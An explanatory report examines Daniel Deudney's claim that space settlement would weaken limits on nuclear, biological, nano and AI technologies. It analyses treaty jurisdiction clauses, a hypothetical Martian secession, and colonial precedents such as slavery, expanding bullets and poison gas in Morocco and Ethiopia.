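# Restraint reversal: does opening new frontiers undo limits on nuclear, biological, nanotechnological and AI development?

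## The argument that new frontiers undo old restraints

Restraint reversal is the weakening or abandonment of an existing limit on a dangerous technology because human activity has expanded into new territory. The term comes from *Dark Skies* (2020), in which Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argues against settling space. In his view, settlements beyond Earth would loosen the treaties that limit nuclear weapons. He also expects them to make it harder for states to reach and keep limits on biotechnology, nanotechnology (building materials and machines out of individual molecules) and artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

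A restraint regime is the set of treaties, laws, norms and inspections that together limit a weapon or technology. A frontier is a territory or physical domain, such as the air or the seabed, that people are beginning to use and where rules are still few or weakly enforced. Earlier frontiers provide evidence for checking claims about the future of space. European states governed and fought in their colonies under different rules from those at home. Aircraft and submarines came into use while diplomats were still drafting rules for them, and governments agreed on treaties for Antarctica and the Moon before anyone could exploit either.

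Deudney thinks space settlement would make disaster more likely, whereas most of its advocates present a second inhabited world as insurance against disaster on Earth. The tenth chapter of his book lists six dangers, one of which is restraint reversal. Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?* quotes his terms for the other five: "malefic geopolitics" (war between worlds), "natural threat amplification" (asteroids as weapons), "hierarchy enablement" (an oppressive world government on Earth), "alien generation" (settlers who evolve into other species) and "monster multiplication" (a growing number of dangers that nobody foresaw).

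Reviewers disagree about how grave Deudney takes restraint reversal to be. The Law & Liberty review calls all six dangers existential. In The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*, Al Globus, an advocate of space settlement, says a table in the book rates restraint reversal and oppressive world government "serious", war and asteroid attack "catastrophic", and only the new species and the unforeseen dangers "existential". The graded ratings make better sense of the argument, because a lapsed treaty doesn't kill anyone directly but raises the odds of a war or an accident that might.

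Globus, an opponent of Deudney's argument, paraphrases the danger and leaves out several steps. Deudney gives those steps in an interview and in passages that other reviewers quote.

### Deudney's reasoning

The argument starts from the idea that the limits on nuclear weapons are incomplete and need constant upkeep. In *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, an interview given while he was writing the book, Deudney (2016) described arms control as a way for states to protect themselves by binding one another and keeping their forces smaller and slower to fire. His only doubt was whether it could go far enough, fast enough. He saw the decades after 1945 as a golden age for such rules, but thought that the results, including the Outer Space Treaty, were by the time of the interview "both taken for granted and decaying".

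Later events partly fit that description. New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian long-range warheads, expired in February 2026, and its text allowed no further extension. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which all but five members forgo nuclear weapons, has lasted much better, though India, Israel and Pakistan never joined it and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

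Deudney ties these limits to space more closely than most writers do. Long-range ballistic missiles spend most of their flight above the atmosphere, so he counts them as humanity's largest space programme and nuclear arms control as, "to a first approximation, space weapons arms control". Globus objects that a space weapon is a weapon based in space, and that the American space programme has not relied on military missiles since its first launchers. Kenneth Roy's (2020) review of the book, also titled *Dark Skies*, adds that the first nuclear weapons travelled by propeller aircraft and that cruise missiles and torpedoes can carry them today. This dispute matters a good deal for Deudney's verdict on the space age so far, but little for restraint reversal, which requires only that nuclear limits exist and depend on continued consent.

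Deudney claims less about the other technologies. In Globus's paraphrase, constraints like the nuclear ones might, at least in principle, be desirable for nanotechnology, biotechnology and artificial superintelligence. Biology already has one such treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, though it covers weapons and not peaceful research. Nanotechnology and superintelligence have no comparable treaty. Where there is no limit to reverse, Deudney's claim becomes that expansion would stop one from forming. That is harder to test, since a treaty that nobody signed leaves little evidence. For some activities, Deudney prefers to go beyond regulation to what he calls relinquishment, "completely forgoing a technology or activity".

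Roy objects that genetic engineering, machine enhancement of the body, nanotechnology and AI promise so much that someone will develop them whatever happens in space, unless a totalitarian world government prevents it. He grants that expansion into space might speed up their development but considers this irrelevant. If he is right, there will be no restraint for a frontier to undo. But the nuclear record is evidence against so flat a prediction. Nuclear weapons are also valuable to those who hold them, yet more than 180 states have promised not to have them. Delay and partial abstention are therefore possible, and a new frontier could still undo them.

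Settlement then adds military pressure. Deudney holds that the civil technologies needed to spread people across the solar system would have far more potential for violence than nuclear weapons, and he sees no reason why independent worlds would avoid the rivalries of independent states. He thinks people on Earth would have to unite and surround the planet with weapons in space. In Globus's summary, the pressure that loosens treaties comes from settlements in cislunar space, the region between Earth and the Moon. The mechanism is probably that each party to an arms treaty gives something up because the others do, so two governments that felt safe under a shared limit on warheads may reconsider it when a third armed community that has not signed the treaty appears overhead.

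This argument is in some tension with another of Deudney's predictions. An outside threat strong enough to unite Earth's states would give them much less reason to arm against one another, so the treaties between them might matter less, or even become easier to keep. Limits on weapons in space would then be most at risk. Restraint reversal looks worst if settlements frighten Earth's governments without uniting them.

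Distance also makes it harder to verify that parties to an agreement are keeping it. Cody Fenwick (2022), in *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney*, reports Deudney's worry that colonies would lie outside Earth's direct sphere of influence. Fenwick mentions this in connection with AI, but it applies to any technology that needs only a laboratory or a factory. Roy observes that a single isolated settlement could continue human genetic modification even if Earth's government and most settlements agreed to forgo it.

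Mars would be difficult to inspect at short notice. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection", and the inspectors may arrive on as little as twelve hours' notice. A spacecraft to Mars ordinarily takes six months or more, and good launch dates occur about every 26 months. *Brightening the Skies* (Crawford, 2022) puts the longest delay for a signal to Mars at 20 minutes, compared with the weeks a letter might have taken between New Hampshire and Georgia in 1787. Cameras and seals that report by radio could therefore do part of an inspector's work, provided the settlers let them run. According to Law & Liberty, the installations needed for large-scale expansion should also be big enough to monitor easily, but enforcement would be difficult because it is unclear what other parties would be willing to do to a great power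 that broke the rules. A hidden biology laboratory would be harder to monitor than a mining fleet because it is small.

Limits therefore loosen, or never form. Deudney writes, in a passage of the book that Crawford quotes, that more territory and stronger machines turn out well only if "restraining institutions" grow to match them in reach and strength. A reader can accept this principle and still doubt Deudney's forecast, which also depends on his judgment that if people cannot establish mutual restraints on Earth, where conditions favour them, they are less likely to manage it in space. His advice, which Perkovich (2022) quotes in a review, is to stay home and first "survival-steer through the nuclear, climate, cyber, bio, and nano revolutions". Crawford accepts the principle but draws the opposite lesson, that governments should build the institutions as they expand.

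### Four routes and a test

A frontier could weaken a restraint in several ways, and Deudney does not distinguish between them. This report separates four of them, using its own labels.

In the threat route, states drop a restraint because they fear attack from or through the new territory. For example, a government might leave a treaty limiting warheads after a rival puts missile interceptors into orbit.

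In the escape route, people move the restrained activity to a place where the rules do not apply or nobody can enforce them. For example, a company might take forbidden embryo research to a private space station.

In the need route, work on the frontier seems to require the restrained technology, so governments make exceptions. For example, engineers who wanted to propel a spacecraft with nuclear explosions would have to ask for an exception.

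In the exemption route, the restraint never covered the new territory or its inhabitants, either because its drafters excluded them or because its parties chose to read it that way. The Hague declaration of 1899 against expanding bullets bound its parties only in wars with one another, so it did not apply to most colonial campaigns.

Deudney's argument relies mainly on threat and escape. It also involves need, because he is concerned that advocates of expansion also promote genetic and machine enhancement for life in space. Roy replies that all four of the technologies that worry Deudney would be useful in space, but none is essential. Exemption fits the definition of restraint reversal least well, because a rule that never applied in a place cannot weaken there. It still belongs in the inquiry because a weapon or practice that stays lawful on the frontier keeps its makers in business and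 its users trained, and they may bring it home.

The routes also need different remedies, because better inspection does not stop a state from arming out of fear, and a promise of peace from the settlers does not close a drafting gap.

A case counts as restraint reversal if it meets four conditions: a restraint was in force, a frontier opened, the restraint weakened, and it would probably have lasted otherwise. The last condition is the hardest to establish because it concerns something that did not happen. The reasons officials gave at the time are some evidence. So is whether the same restraint held in places the frontier did not affect, since a rule that its parties were already breaking at home was probably weakening for other reasons. The timing may also rule out the frontier as the cause, if the decline began before anyone reached the new territory. A restraint that survives the opening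 of a frontier is evidence against Deudney's generalisation, and one that states create because a frontier is opening is stronger evidence against it.

### What the treaties already cover

Whether settlers could escape a treaty by moving depends first on its jurisdiction clause, which defines the places and people a state must hold to the treaty. The clauses in four of the main weapons treaties differ in ways that would matter on another planet.

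| Treaty and article | Words that set its reach | Duty they attach to |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963), Art. I | "at any place under its jurisdiction or control" | Prohibit, prevent and refrain from nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), Art. III | "under its jurisdiction, or carried out under its control anywhere" | Accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use, there as well as on national territory |
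| Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Art. IV | "under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere" | Prohibit and prevent the making and keeping of biological weapons, there as well as on national territory |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), Art. VII | "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality" | Extend criminal law to citizens wherever they are, besides policing places under its jurisdiction or control |

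All four clauses apply beyond the atmosphere. Three of them contain the word "anywhere", and the test ban names outer space. They also apply outside a state's own territory, wherever it has jurisdiction or control. Jurisdiction is the legal authority to make and apply rules for a place or a person, and control is actual power over a place. A state that has either must act, but it has no duty to prevent what happens where it has neither.

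The gaps are elsewhere in the treaties. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards, the inspections and accounts by which the International Atomic Energy Agency tracks nuclear material, only for states without nuclear weapons. A reactor on a Mars base that belonged to the United States, Russia, China, France or Britain would fall outside that requirement, as many of their reactors on Earth do. The Biological Weapons Convention has a broad jurisdiction clause but no inspectorate, so compliance depends mostly on each party's word, on Mars as on Earth. Of the four treaties, only the Chemical Weapons Convention has a jurisdiction clause that covers people by nationality wherever they are, so it would bind a party's citizen even on an unclaimed asteroid. But that rule covers only natural persons, not companies, and it doesn't apply to anyone who gives up the nationality or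 never had it.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 links these clauses to other worlds. Four of its articles matter most.

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty rules out "national appropriation by claim of sovereignty" or by any other means. No party can make part of Mars its territory, so states lack the usual basis for applying their laws there.

Article VIII instead provides that the state of registry, which is the state that has entered a space object on its register, "shall retain jurisdiction and control over such object, and over any personnel thereof". A habitat on Mars is then legally somewhat like a ship on the high seas, because it is in a place that belongs to nobody but remains under the law of its state of registry.

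Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, states bear international responsibility for their national activities in space, including those of private companies. Private activities also require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state.

The Outer Space Treaty's arms control provisions are in Article IV, which bars parties from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, installing them on celestial bodies or stationing them in space in any other manner. It also forbids military bases, weapons tests and military manoeuvres on the Moon and other celestial bodies. It does not forbid nuclear reactors or ballistic missiles that cross space on their way to a target.

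Together, these articles rule out the simplest version of the escape route, in which distance alone would free a habitat from the weapons treaties. A habitat launched from Earth and entered on a register is under a state's jurisdiction, and those treaties bind a state in places "under its jurisdiction".

### A Mars base declares independence

To see where the duties would lapse, suppose a company in Luxembourg lands a habitat on Mars. Luxembourg has no nuclear weapons, has joined all five treaties, and enters the habitat on its register.

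At first the coverage is nearly complete. Luxembourg must license and continually supervise the company. It must also accept safeguards on the fuel in the base's reactor, keep biological and chemical weapons out of the laboratories, and forbid any nuclear explosion. Under Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty, representatives of other parties may visit the base on a basis of reciprocity, after reasonable notice. An inspection might take a year to arrange, but it is clear that Luxembourg is the government responsible.

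Then the base grows. Residents dig tunnels and build halls from Martian rock, and some of them have children. Article VIII is now less help, because it preserves jurisdiction over an object "launched into outer space", and the tunnels and halls were built on Mars. The article's next sentence, which protects ownership, mentions objects "landed or constructed on a celestial body", so the drafters had local construction in mind and left it out of the sentence on jurisdiction. It is also unclear whether a child born in the base counts as "personnel". The gap does little harm at first. The company still operates under a Luxembourg licence, which keeps its work a national activity under Article VI, and the base is under Luxembourg's control as long as the residents obey its officials.

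If the residents declare independence and expel the company's managers, Luxembourg keeps its jurisdiction, at least over the original structure, because the habitat is still on the register and the Outer Space Treaty makes no provision for secession. Luxembourg therefore still has a duty under the Biological Weapons Convention to take "any necessary measures". It can stop supply ships, freeze the company's accounts and prosecute residents who come back, but it no longer controls the habitat and cannot enter the laboratory. The restraint therefore remains law, but the only government responsible for it cannot enforce it.

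The duty itself ends later, when Luxembourg gives up its claim, most plausibly by recognising the settlement as a state. Luxembourg then has neither jurisdiction nor control there, and no obligation to prevent what happens. Parties to the test ban still may not encourage or take part in a forbidden explosion anywhere, and parties to the biological and chemical conventions still may not help others acquire the weapons those treaties ban. Residents who kept Luxembourg citizenship remain subject to its law on chemical weapons, but their children, who are citizens of the new state only, are not.

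The new state has signed no treaties, and international law has not settled whether it inherits Luxembourg's. Under a 1978 convention on the succession of states, former dependencies are not bound by their predecessor's treaties, but regions that break away are. Only some two dozen states have joined the convention, and a Martian settlement could claim to be either a former dependency or a breakaway region. Customary law, which binds states without their signature, would restrain the settlement only in part. Most lawyers hold that it bans the use of chemical and biological weapons, but few would say it bans the possession of nuclear ones. If the settlement joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would have to join as a state without nuclear weapons, because only states that had tested one before 1967 can join as nuclear-weapon states.

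Control and legal duty thus end at different times, possibly decades apart. Recognition is a political decision for governments on Earth, which could attach conditions such as adherence to the weapons treaties. A state can also leave a treaty without going to Mars. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows withdrawal on three months' notice when extraordinary events have put a state's supreme interests at risk, and the Outer Space Treaty allows it on one year's notice. The threat route therefore matters more than escape for governments, while escape matters for companies, sects and settlers, who have no right of withdrawal.

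### Objections to the argument as a whole

Globus complains that *Dark Skies* never compares a future with settlements to a future without them. His own comparison favors settlement. He notes that nuclear missiles already exist, while the first settlement is many decades off, and that a large nuclear war would no longer wipe out humanity if some people lived beyond Earth. The complaint is fair, but he measures the chance that the species survives, while restraint reversal is a claim about whether limits on weapons and technologies hold. Settlement might weaken treaties and also improve the odds that some people would survive if those treaties failed. For restraint, the relevant comparison is the last condition of the test, whether the limit would have lasted if the frontier had stayed closed.

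He also sees distance as an advantage, because thousands or millions of kilometres of vacuum would hinder the spread of dangerous technologies, and researchers could do risky work in isolated stations that someone could destroy if it went wrong. Roy makes the same suggestion. Isolation would help against accidents, since an escaped organism does not cross a vacuum unaided. It would help less against people who intend harm, and it would also keep out inspectors. Being able to destroy a station would require weapons in space, aimed at a civilian laboratory and controlled by an authority whose orders its residents would have to accept. A settlement that had just declared independence would see those weapons as a threat.

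Globus writes of the book, "Nothing is quantified, ever," but it is hard to see what the numbers would be for restraint reversal. Frontiers open rarely and treaties differ, so a frequency drawn from a handful of cases would look more precise than it was. Historical cases can show which way the effect runs and how often something else explains it. If most restraints turned out to hold, that would count against Deudney's argument, but it would not be enough evidence to estimate the probability of a treaty collapse in 2300.

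Several reviewers doubt the argument because it looks so far ahead. Globus allows that military tension between Earth and nearby settlements might prevent successful treaties, but says that other factors could dominate and that treaties can do harm if one side cheats. He thinks it unwise to give up the safety of a second home for humanity in return for a small and uncertain improvement in the conditions for negotiations centuries from now. A reviewer in The New Atlantis finds Deudney's theory too deterministic for such long forecasts. English colonists in America took about 150 years to rebel, and the reviewer would double or triple that interval because space colonies would be much harder to found, leaving 300 to 450 years to adapt before any reckoning between Earth and Mars.

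Deudney conceded in 2016 that none of this was about to happen, but argued that large-scale expansion would be very difficult to stop once it had begun. For restraint reversal in particular, a better reply is that treaties can weaken long before anyone rebels. States arm against what they expect a rival to do, and exceptions for a new technology usually come up while engineers are still planning to use it. A dispute over weapons in Earth orbit requires only two governments with rockets, not the centuries of settlement that may have to precede a war between Earth and Mars.

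For the same reason, the argument does not require space to be unusually dangerous. Milligan (2024), in *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*, criticises Deudney for treating space as a "special domain" that tends towards catastrophe, and would rather treat it as a normal one, where expansion brings benefits and specific harms. Arms treaties have failed in normal domains through ordinary rivalry and neglect. If space is a normal domain, restraint reversal becomes a risk to weigh case by case, which roughly fits the rating "serious".

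Peter McCluskey, who counts himself among Deudney's adversaries, concentrates on political unity in his review of the book on his blog, Bayesian Investor. Deudney expects distance, cultural drift and genetic change to divide settlers from Earth, but McCluskey finds his analysis of these mechanisms fairly weak. He finds the position a bit stronger when he considers a historical analogy, in which people who all still live in Africa must decide whether to let some of them colonise Eurasia. Those who left diverged culturally and genetically, and their descendants became strong enough to push central Africa around.

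McCluskey compares this with Britain's expansion. From about 1600 the British expanded into North America and Australia, and North America eventually became the stronger military power. He counts roughly 11 years of war in four centuries of mostly cooperative relations, less than 3 per cent of the time, and thinks this should reassure Deudney. He acknowledges that expansion went badly for many people who were not British, but thinks empty worlds have no equivalent population.

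He is also less optimistic than Deudney that arms control can be stable and effective, and he expects more from wealth and longer lives as causes of peace. His doubt about arms control matters more for restraint reversal than the count of wars does. If arms treaties tend to fail anyway, a frontier that opens shortly before one fails did not necessarily cause the failure, and the last condition of the test is not met. Neither of his analogies can settle the point, because both concern unity and war. A mother country and its colonies can stay at peace for centuries while the colonists do things that the law at home forbids.

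## European colonies: slavery, expanding bullets and poison gas

Most of the analogies in arguments about settling space come from European empires. For four centuries, governments and settlers did things overseas that they restrained at home. Much of this record concerns rules that never applied in the colonies, so it is evidence for the exemption route. Colonies much more rarely undid a rule that already held in Europe, so the record supports Deudney less strongly than it first appears to.

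### No peace beyond the line

In 1559 France and Spain ended decades of war with the Treaty of Cateau-Cambrésis. Their negotiators could not agree whether French ships should be allowed to sail to the Americas, where Spain claimed a monopoly, so the written treaty omitted the question. Many historians have held that the negotiators agreed orally that violence between French and Spanish subjects would not breach the peace if it happened west of a certain meridian in the Atlantic and south of the Tropic of Cancer. This idea is often summarized as "no peace beyond the line".

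The evidence for this spoken bargain is mainly the negotiators' reports to their courts and later references to it. Mattingly (1962), in *No Peace Beyond What Line?*, doubted that anyone had agreed on a fixed line. Louis XIII of France did later draw one, in 1634, when he forbade his subjects to attack Spanish and Portuguese ships north of the Tropic of Cancer and east of El Hierro in the Canary Islands. This left them free to attack those ships elsewhere.

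Europeans fought each other in the Americas while their kings were at peace, whatever the diplomats had agreed. In 1565 Spanish troops under Pedro Menéndez de Avilés destroyed a French settlement in Florida and killed most of the Frenchmen who surrendered. The French court protested but did not go to war.

This is purely a case of exemption, because neither crown had accepted a limit in the Americas that it could later abandon. The gap may have helped the peace in Europe, since insisting on settling the American question might have prevented any treaty. The gap narrowed once both sides had something to lose in the Americas. In the Treaty of Madrid of 1670, Spain recognised England's American colonies and both governments promised to stop the raiding, but enforcement took longer. Six months later the privateer Henry Morgan sacked Panama. The English government arrested him and brought him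 to London, but later knighted him and sent him back to Jamaica as lieutenant-governor.

### Slavery abroad and at home

The limit on slavery in Europe comes closer to being a restraint that a frontier reversed. About a tenth of the people recorded in the Domesday survey of England in 1086 were slaves, and about a century later there were hardly any. But no statute had abolished slavery, and in 1547 Parliament made enslavement a punishment for vagrants, though it repealed the law within three years. The rule was firmer in France, where in 1571 the high court at Bordeaux freed a group of Africans whom a merchant had put up for sale, ruling that France did not permit slavery.

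English colonists landed in Barbados in 1627 and at first relied on indentured servants from Britain, who worked for a fixed number of years to pay for their passage. In 1636 the governor and his council resolved that Africans and Native Americans brought for sale would serve for life unless a contract stated otherwise. Sugar planting spread in the 1640s, and planters bought enslaved Africans in large numbers.

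The Barbados assembly passed a full slave code in 1661. Its members observed in the preamble that English law gave them no guidance on governing slaves, so they wrote their own rules. The code denied juries to enslaved people accused of serious crimes, and a master who deliberately killed his own slave owed only a fine. Jamaica's legislators copied the code within a few years, and South Carolina's legislators later drew on it.

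The planters' need for labour explains this better than distance alone. They wanted workers they could hold for life, and a government that shared in the profits allowed it. Colonial charters commonly required local laws to agree with English law as far as was convenient, and the crown could have objected. Instead it chartered a company to supply the planters with captives.

Acceptance of slavery then spread from the colonies back to Europe. Planters brought enslaved servants on visits to England and wanted to be sure of keeping them. In 1729 the crown's two senior law officers, Philip Yorke and Charles Talbot, advised that neither arrival in Britain nor baptism made a slave free. In France, a royal edict of 1716 allowed colonists to bring slaves into the kingdom and keep them if they followed certain formalities. The Parlement of Paris, France's most important high court, refused to register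 it. The French case comes close to meeting all four conditions of the test: judges had applied a rule against slavery, colonies opened, the king made an exception for colonists, and it is hard to see why he would have done so without the colonies.

*Somerset v Stewart* (1772) weakened the colonial rule on slavery in England. Charles Stewart, a customs official, had bought James Somerset in Virginia and taken him to London. Somerset escaped in 1771, but Stewart had him seized and put in irons on a ship bound for Jamaica, where the captain was to sell him. Lord Mansfield, the chief justice, ordered Somerset's release, reasoning that slavery was so odious that only positive law (a definite enactment) could support it, and that England had no such law.

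His decision did not affect slavery in Barbados and Jamaica, whose assemblies had passed the kind of law he found missing in England. In 1827 another English judge, Lord Stowell, held that Grace Jones, who had lived in England, became a slave again when she returned to Antigua. Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833. The colonial exception therefore unsettled the law in England for some decades and lasted about sixty years longer in the colonies. Slavery is an institution, not a technology, so it bears on Deudney's argument only indirectly, as evidence of how profit and distance can together produce exceptions.

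### Expanding bullets at The Hague

Colonial war also affected early arms control. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, European governments gave up explosive bullets weighing less than 400 grams, reasoning that it was enough to disable a soldier and that a bullet bursting inside him caused needless suffering. British diplomats insisted that the promise apply only in wars among the parties, so it did not protect most of the people European armies were fighting in Asia and Africa.

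Thirty years later the argument was about expanding bullets. In the 1890s armies adopted rifles that fired small, fast bullets fully covered in hard metal. *Bullets That Do Not Kill* (Abbenhuis, 2026) recounts that contemporaries called these bullets "humanitarian" because they made smaller, cleaner wounds than the heavy lead bullets they replaced. British veterans of the 1895 Chitral campaign, on India's north-western frontier, complained that the new bullets did not stop a charging man. The arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, responded by making a bullet with its soft lead core exposed at the tip, so that it flattened in the body.

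Delegates from Switzerland and the Netherlands raised the subject of expanding bullets at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Major General Sir John Ardagh, the British military delegate, replied that a civilised soldier who had been shot would lie down and wait for a stretcher, but a "fanatical barbarian" would keep running, and before anyone could explain the rules to him "he may have cut off your head". In a later address he mentioned a man in India who had walked to a British hospital with five bullet wounds. Arthur Raffalovich, a Russian delegate, answered that savage and civilised enemies were both men and deserved the same treatment.

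The conference adopted the ban by 22 votes to two, with Britain and the United States against and Portugal abstaining. Unlike Ardagh, the American delegate, Captain William Crozier, objected that the wording might push inventors towards something crueller and that the conference was condemning a bullet without evidence.

The *Declaration on the Use of Bullets Which Expand or Flatten Easily*, signed on 29 July 1899, did not include Raffalovich's principle. It was "only binding for the Contracting Powers" in a war between two or more of them, and it ceased to bind them if a state outside the agreement joined either side. The companion declarations on gas shells and on bombing from balloons had similar limits. A party could therefore fire expanding bullets at Afghans, Sudanese or Zulus without violating the declaration, because none of them had signed it or been invited to.

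This makes Ardagh's speech puzzling, since he was asking for a freedom that the draft already gave him. *'Explosive Missals'* (2014), a study of the diplomatic correspondence, argues that Britain wanted the bullets for a European war, in which its small army would need every technical advantage, and used colonial war as a pretext. Ardagh wrote that he could have accepted the ban if he had not doubted that the ordinary British bullet was good enough for "civilized warfare". Chas, in *Against the laws of humanity*, gives more weight to the army's belief that it needed the bullets in the colonies. The two motives are compatible, and officials may also have feared that any ban would discredit the colonial use that it technically allowed. If the study of the correspondence is right, Britain was going to stock a weapon for European war that soldiers had demanded on a frontier, and the conference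 was an obstacle to this.

The army's next actions do not follow a simple division between home and colony. In June 1899, according to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, one member asked whether the government would also give up the bullet in wars with "semi-civilised or savage people". In July a minister told the House that the army had sent the Mark IV, an expanding bullet made at Woolwich in London, to South Africa, and the Irish member John Dillon cried "Shame!" War with the Boer republics began in October. Two weeks later the same minister told the House that British troops there had used no hollow-pointed bullets, only fully covered ones.

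Britain had no treaty duty to hold back, because neither it nor the Boers had joined the declaration. Yet when British troops fought in Somaliland a few years later, an officer complained that the ordinary bullet had poor stopping power, and the old demand for a stronger one revived. T. E. Holland, an Oxford professor of international law, wrote in *The Times* in May 1903 that the declaration was "waste-paper" for states outside it, although a general rule against weapons causing superfluous injury still applied. South Africa is farther from London than Somaliland, so the difference in treatment probably had more to do with who the enemy was than with distance. The Boers were white, Christian and closely watched by the European press.

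Britain changed its position in 1907 and joined the declarations on bullets and gas. Its minister at The Hague notified the Dutch government on 30 August (UK government, *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations Signed at The Hague*, 1907). The declarations applied only to wars between their parties, and that kind of limit outlasted the empires. The 1998 Rome Statute, which founded the International Criminal Court, at first made using expanding bullets a crime only in wars between states. Its members extended the crime to internal wars in 2010. The United States still holds that such bullets are unlawful only if they are designed to cause superfluous injury.

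### Gas in Morocco and Ethiopia

After the First World War, governments tried again to ban chemical weapons. The Geneva Protocol, signed on 17 June 1925, prohibits its parties from using poison gas and germ weapons in war against each other, but not from making or storing them. NTI's *Geneva Protocol*, a guide by an American arms control organisation, adds that the treaty has no means of verification and implicitly leaves out civil wars. Many governments reserved the right to retaliate with gas, so in practice they had promised only not to use it first.

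Spain was already using gas in Morocco. In July 1921 fighters from the Rif mountains under Abd el-Krim destroyed a Spanish army at Annual, killing thousands of soldiers. Spain turned to mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lungs and stays on the ground for days. *Deadly embrace* (Balfour, 2002) describes how Spanish aircraft dropped large quantities of it on civilians. Officers used code words for the bombs, and although a few newspapers picked up the story, the government largely succeeded in hiding the campaign (Balfour, *Author's response*). The scale is uncertain, but the news site Bladi reports that a factory in Seville was making about 350 bombs a day in 1924 (*Spain Used Chemical Weapons Against Civilians in 1920s Rif War, Historians Confirm*).

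France joined the war in 1925. Martínez (2025) uses French, British and other archives to trace French gas supplies through the port of Kenitra to stores near the front.

Spain was probably not breaking agreements it had joined, although Bladi's article repeats the common claim that it was. The 1899 gas declaration bound its parties only in wars between them, and the Rif had no recognised state that could have joined. Spain signed the Protocol while its aircraft were still dropping gas, but did not ratify it until 1929, two years after the war ended.

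The supplier, by contrast, came from a country that the Treaty of Versailles forbade to make chemical weapons. The German chemist Hugo Stoltzenberg sold Spain both gas and the plans for a factory near Madrid, so a colonial war gave business to an industry that the victors of 1918 had tried to close. This is a clear case of the escape route, because Stoltzenberg worked where the ban on German manufacture did not apply.

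Ethiopia is a harder case for defenders of treaties. It was an independent member of the League of Nations, and Italy had ratified the Protocol in 1928. Italian troops invaded on 3 October 1935. Ethiopia acceded on 7 October, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, so both sides were bound from the first week of the war.

Mussolini authorised gas that same month. From late December, Italian aircraft dropped mustard gas bombs on troops, villages and river crossings, and later sprayed liquid mustard agent. Estimates of the total range from about 300 to 500 tonnes. Most Ethiopian soldiers had no masks, and many fought barefoot on contaminated ground. Nobody was able to count the casualties, but one Soviet estimate attributed 15,000 of 50,000 Ethiopian casualties to chemical weapons.

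Italian officials defended using the gas as a reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities, including the killing of a captured airman and the use of expanding bullets. The airman died on 26 December, several days after the first mustard gas attacks.

The League had already found Italy guilty of aggression in October, and its members imposed economic sanctions in November. The sanctions left out oil, which Italy's army and air force depended on, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. League members added no penalty for the use of gas. In April 1936 the League's Council reminded both governments that they were parties to the Protocol. The emperor, Haile Selassie, described the spraying to the League's Assembly on 30 June, eight weeks after Italian troops entered his capital. League members lifted the sanctions in July.

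| War | Was the attacker bound by the Protocol? | Was the opponent? |
|---|---|---|
| Spain in the Rif, to 1927 | No, ratified in 1929 | No |
| Italy in Libya, to 1930 | Yes, from 1928 | No |
| Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Yes | Yes |
| Japan in China, from the late 1930s | No, signed but had not ratified | Yes |

A list the British government gave Parliament in June 1937, printed in Hansard's *Gas Warfare Geneva Protocol*, confirms the positions of Italy, Ethiopia, China and Japan on the Protocol. The war in Ethiopia is the only one in the table in which the Protocol applied in full, and Italy broke it. Better drafting would have made no difference there. The four opponents were alike in that none could retaliate in kind on any scale.

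In *Chemical Warfare in the 1920s & 30s*, Sebastian Balfour lists Britain among the states that launched chemical offensives, and Iraq and Afghanistan among the places where they were launched. The claim about Iraq is disputed. In 2009 the historian R. M. Douglas concluded that British forces had considered using gas there but had not done so.

### Why the gas did not reach Europe's battlefields

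In April 1936 the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, asked what guarantee anyone had against gas in Europe if a great European nation that had signed the Protocol used it in Africa. By the outbreak of war in 1939, the British government had issued tens of millions of gas masks.

During the Second World War, the armies of Europe fought for nearly six years without regularly using gas as a weapon against one another. Italy did not use mustard gas against British or French troops. German officials did murder millions of prisoners with gas in extermination camps and killing vans.

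The Protocol may have helped, since Britain, France and Germany assured one another in September 1939 that they would observe it. But what leaders considered points more strongly to fear of retaliation. British commanders planned to spray gas on the beaches if Germany invaded in 1940. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his chiefs of staff to study using gas against German cities, and they advised against it, partly because Germany could retaliate. President Roosevelt promised in 1943 that the United States would not use gas first but would retaliate against any enemy that did. Fear of retaliation also fits the conduct of Japan's army, which used gas in China but avoided it against American forces.

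Baldwin's forecast was therefore wrong about gas, but colonial war did change Europe in another way. Balfour argues that the fighting in Morocco produced a brutalised army that was ready to intervene in politics and played a crucial part in Franco's victory in the Spanish Civil War. Officers who had learned in the Rif to treat villagers as targets commanded troops in Spain from 1936 and brought their habits of reprisal and terror with them. They made little use of gas there, even though the Protocol did not cover civil wars.

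### Uneven law and chartered companies

The historian Lauren Benton argues in *A Search for Sovereignty* (2010) that colonies had uneven law rather than no law. Empires controlled sea lanes, rivers, ports and forts, but their officials had little power in the large areas between. People took law with them along these routes. Ships' captains judged their crews, explorers accused one another of treason, and settlers petitioned distant kings, because they all expected a court to examine their conduct one day.

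Even pirates prepared for trial. William Kidd, who held a royal commission to hunt pirates and French ships, seized a merchant vessel in the Indian Ocean in 1698 and kept the French passes he found aboard, since they might prove the ship was a lawful prize. He could not produce them at his trial in London and was hanged in 1701.

Her account fits these cases better than the idea that Europeans escaped the law in their colonies. The planters of Barbados passed a statute on slavery, and the delegates at The Hague specified whom their promise protected. Law could also apply unevenly within one campaign. British troops fired expanding bullets in the Sudan in 1898, yet *Civilising Violence* (2023) traces how British officials came to apply the Geneva Convention, the treaty on care of the wounded, to the battle of Omdurman that year. A frontier of this kind gives more reason to ask who writes the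 exceptions than to fear that all limits will vanish.

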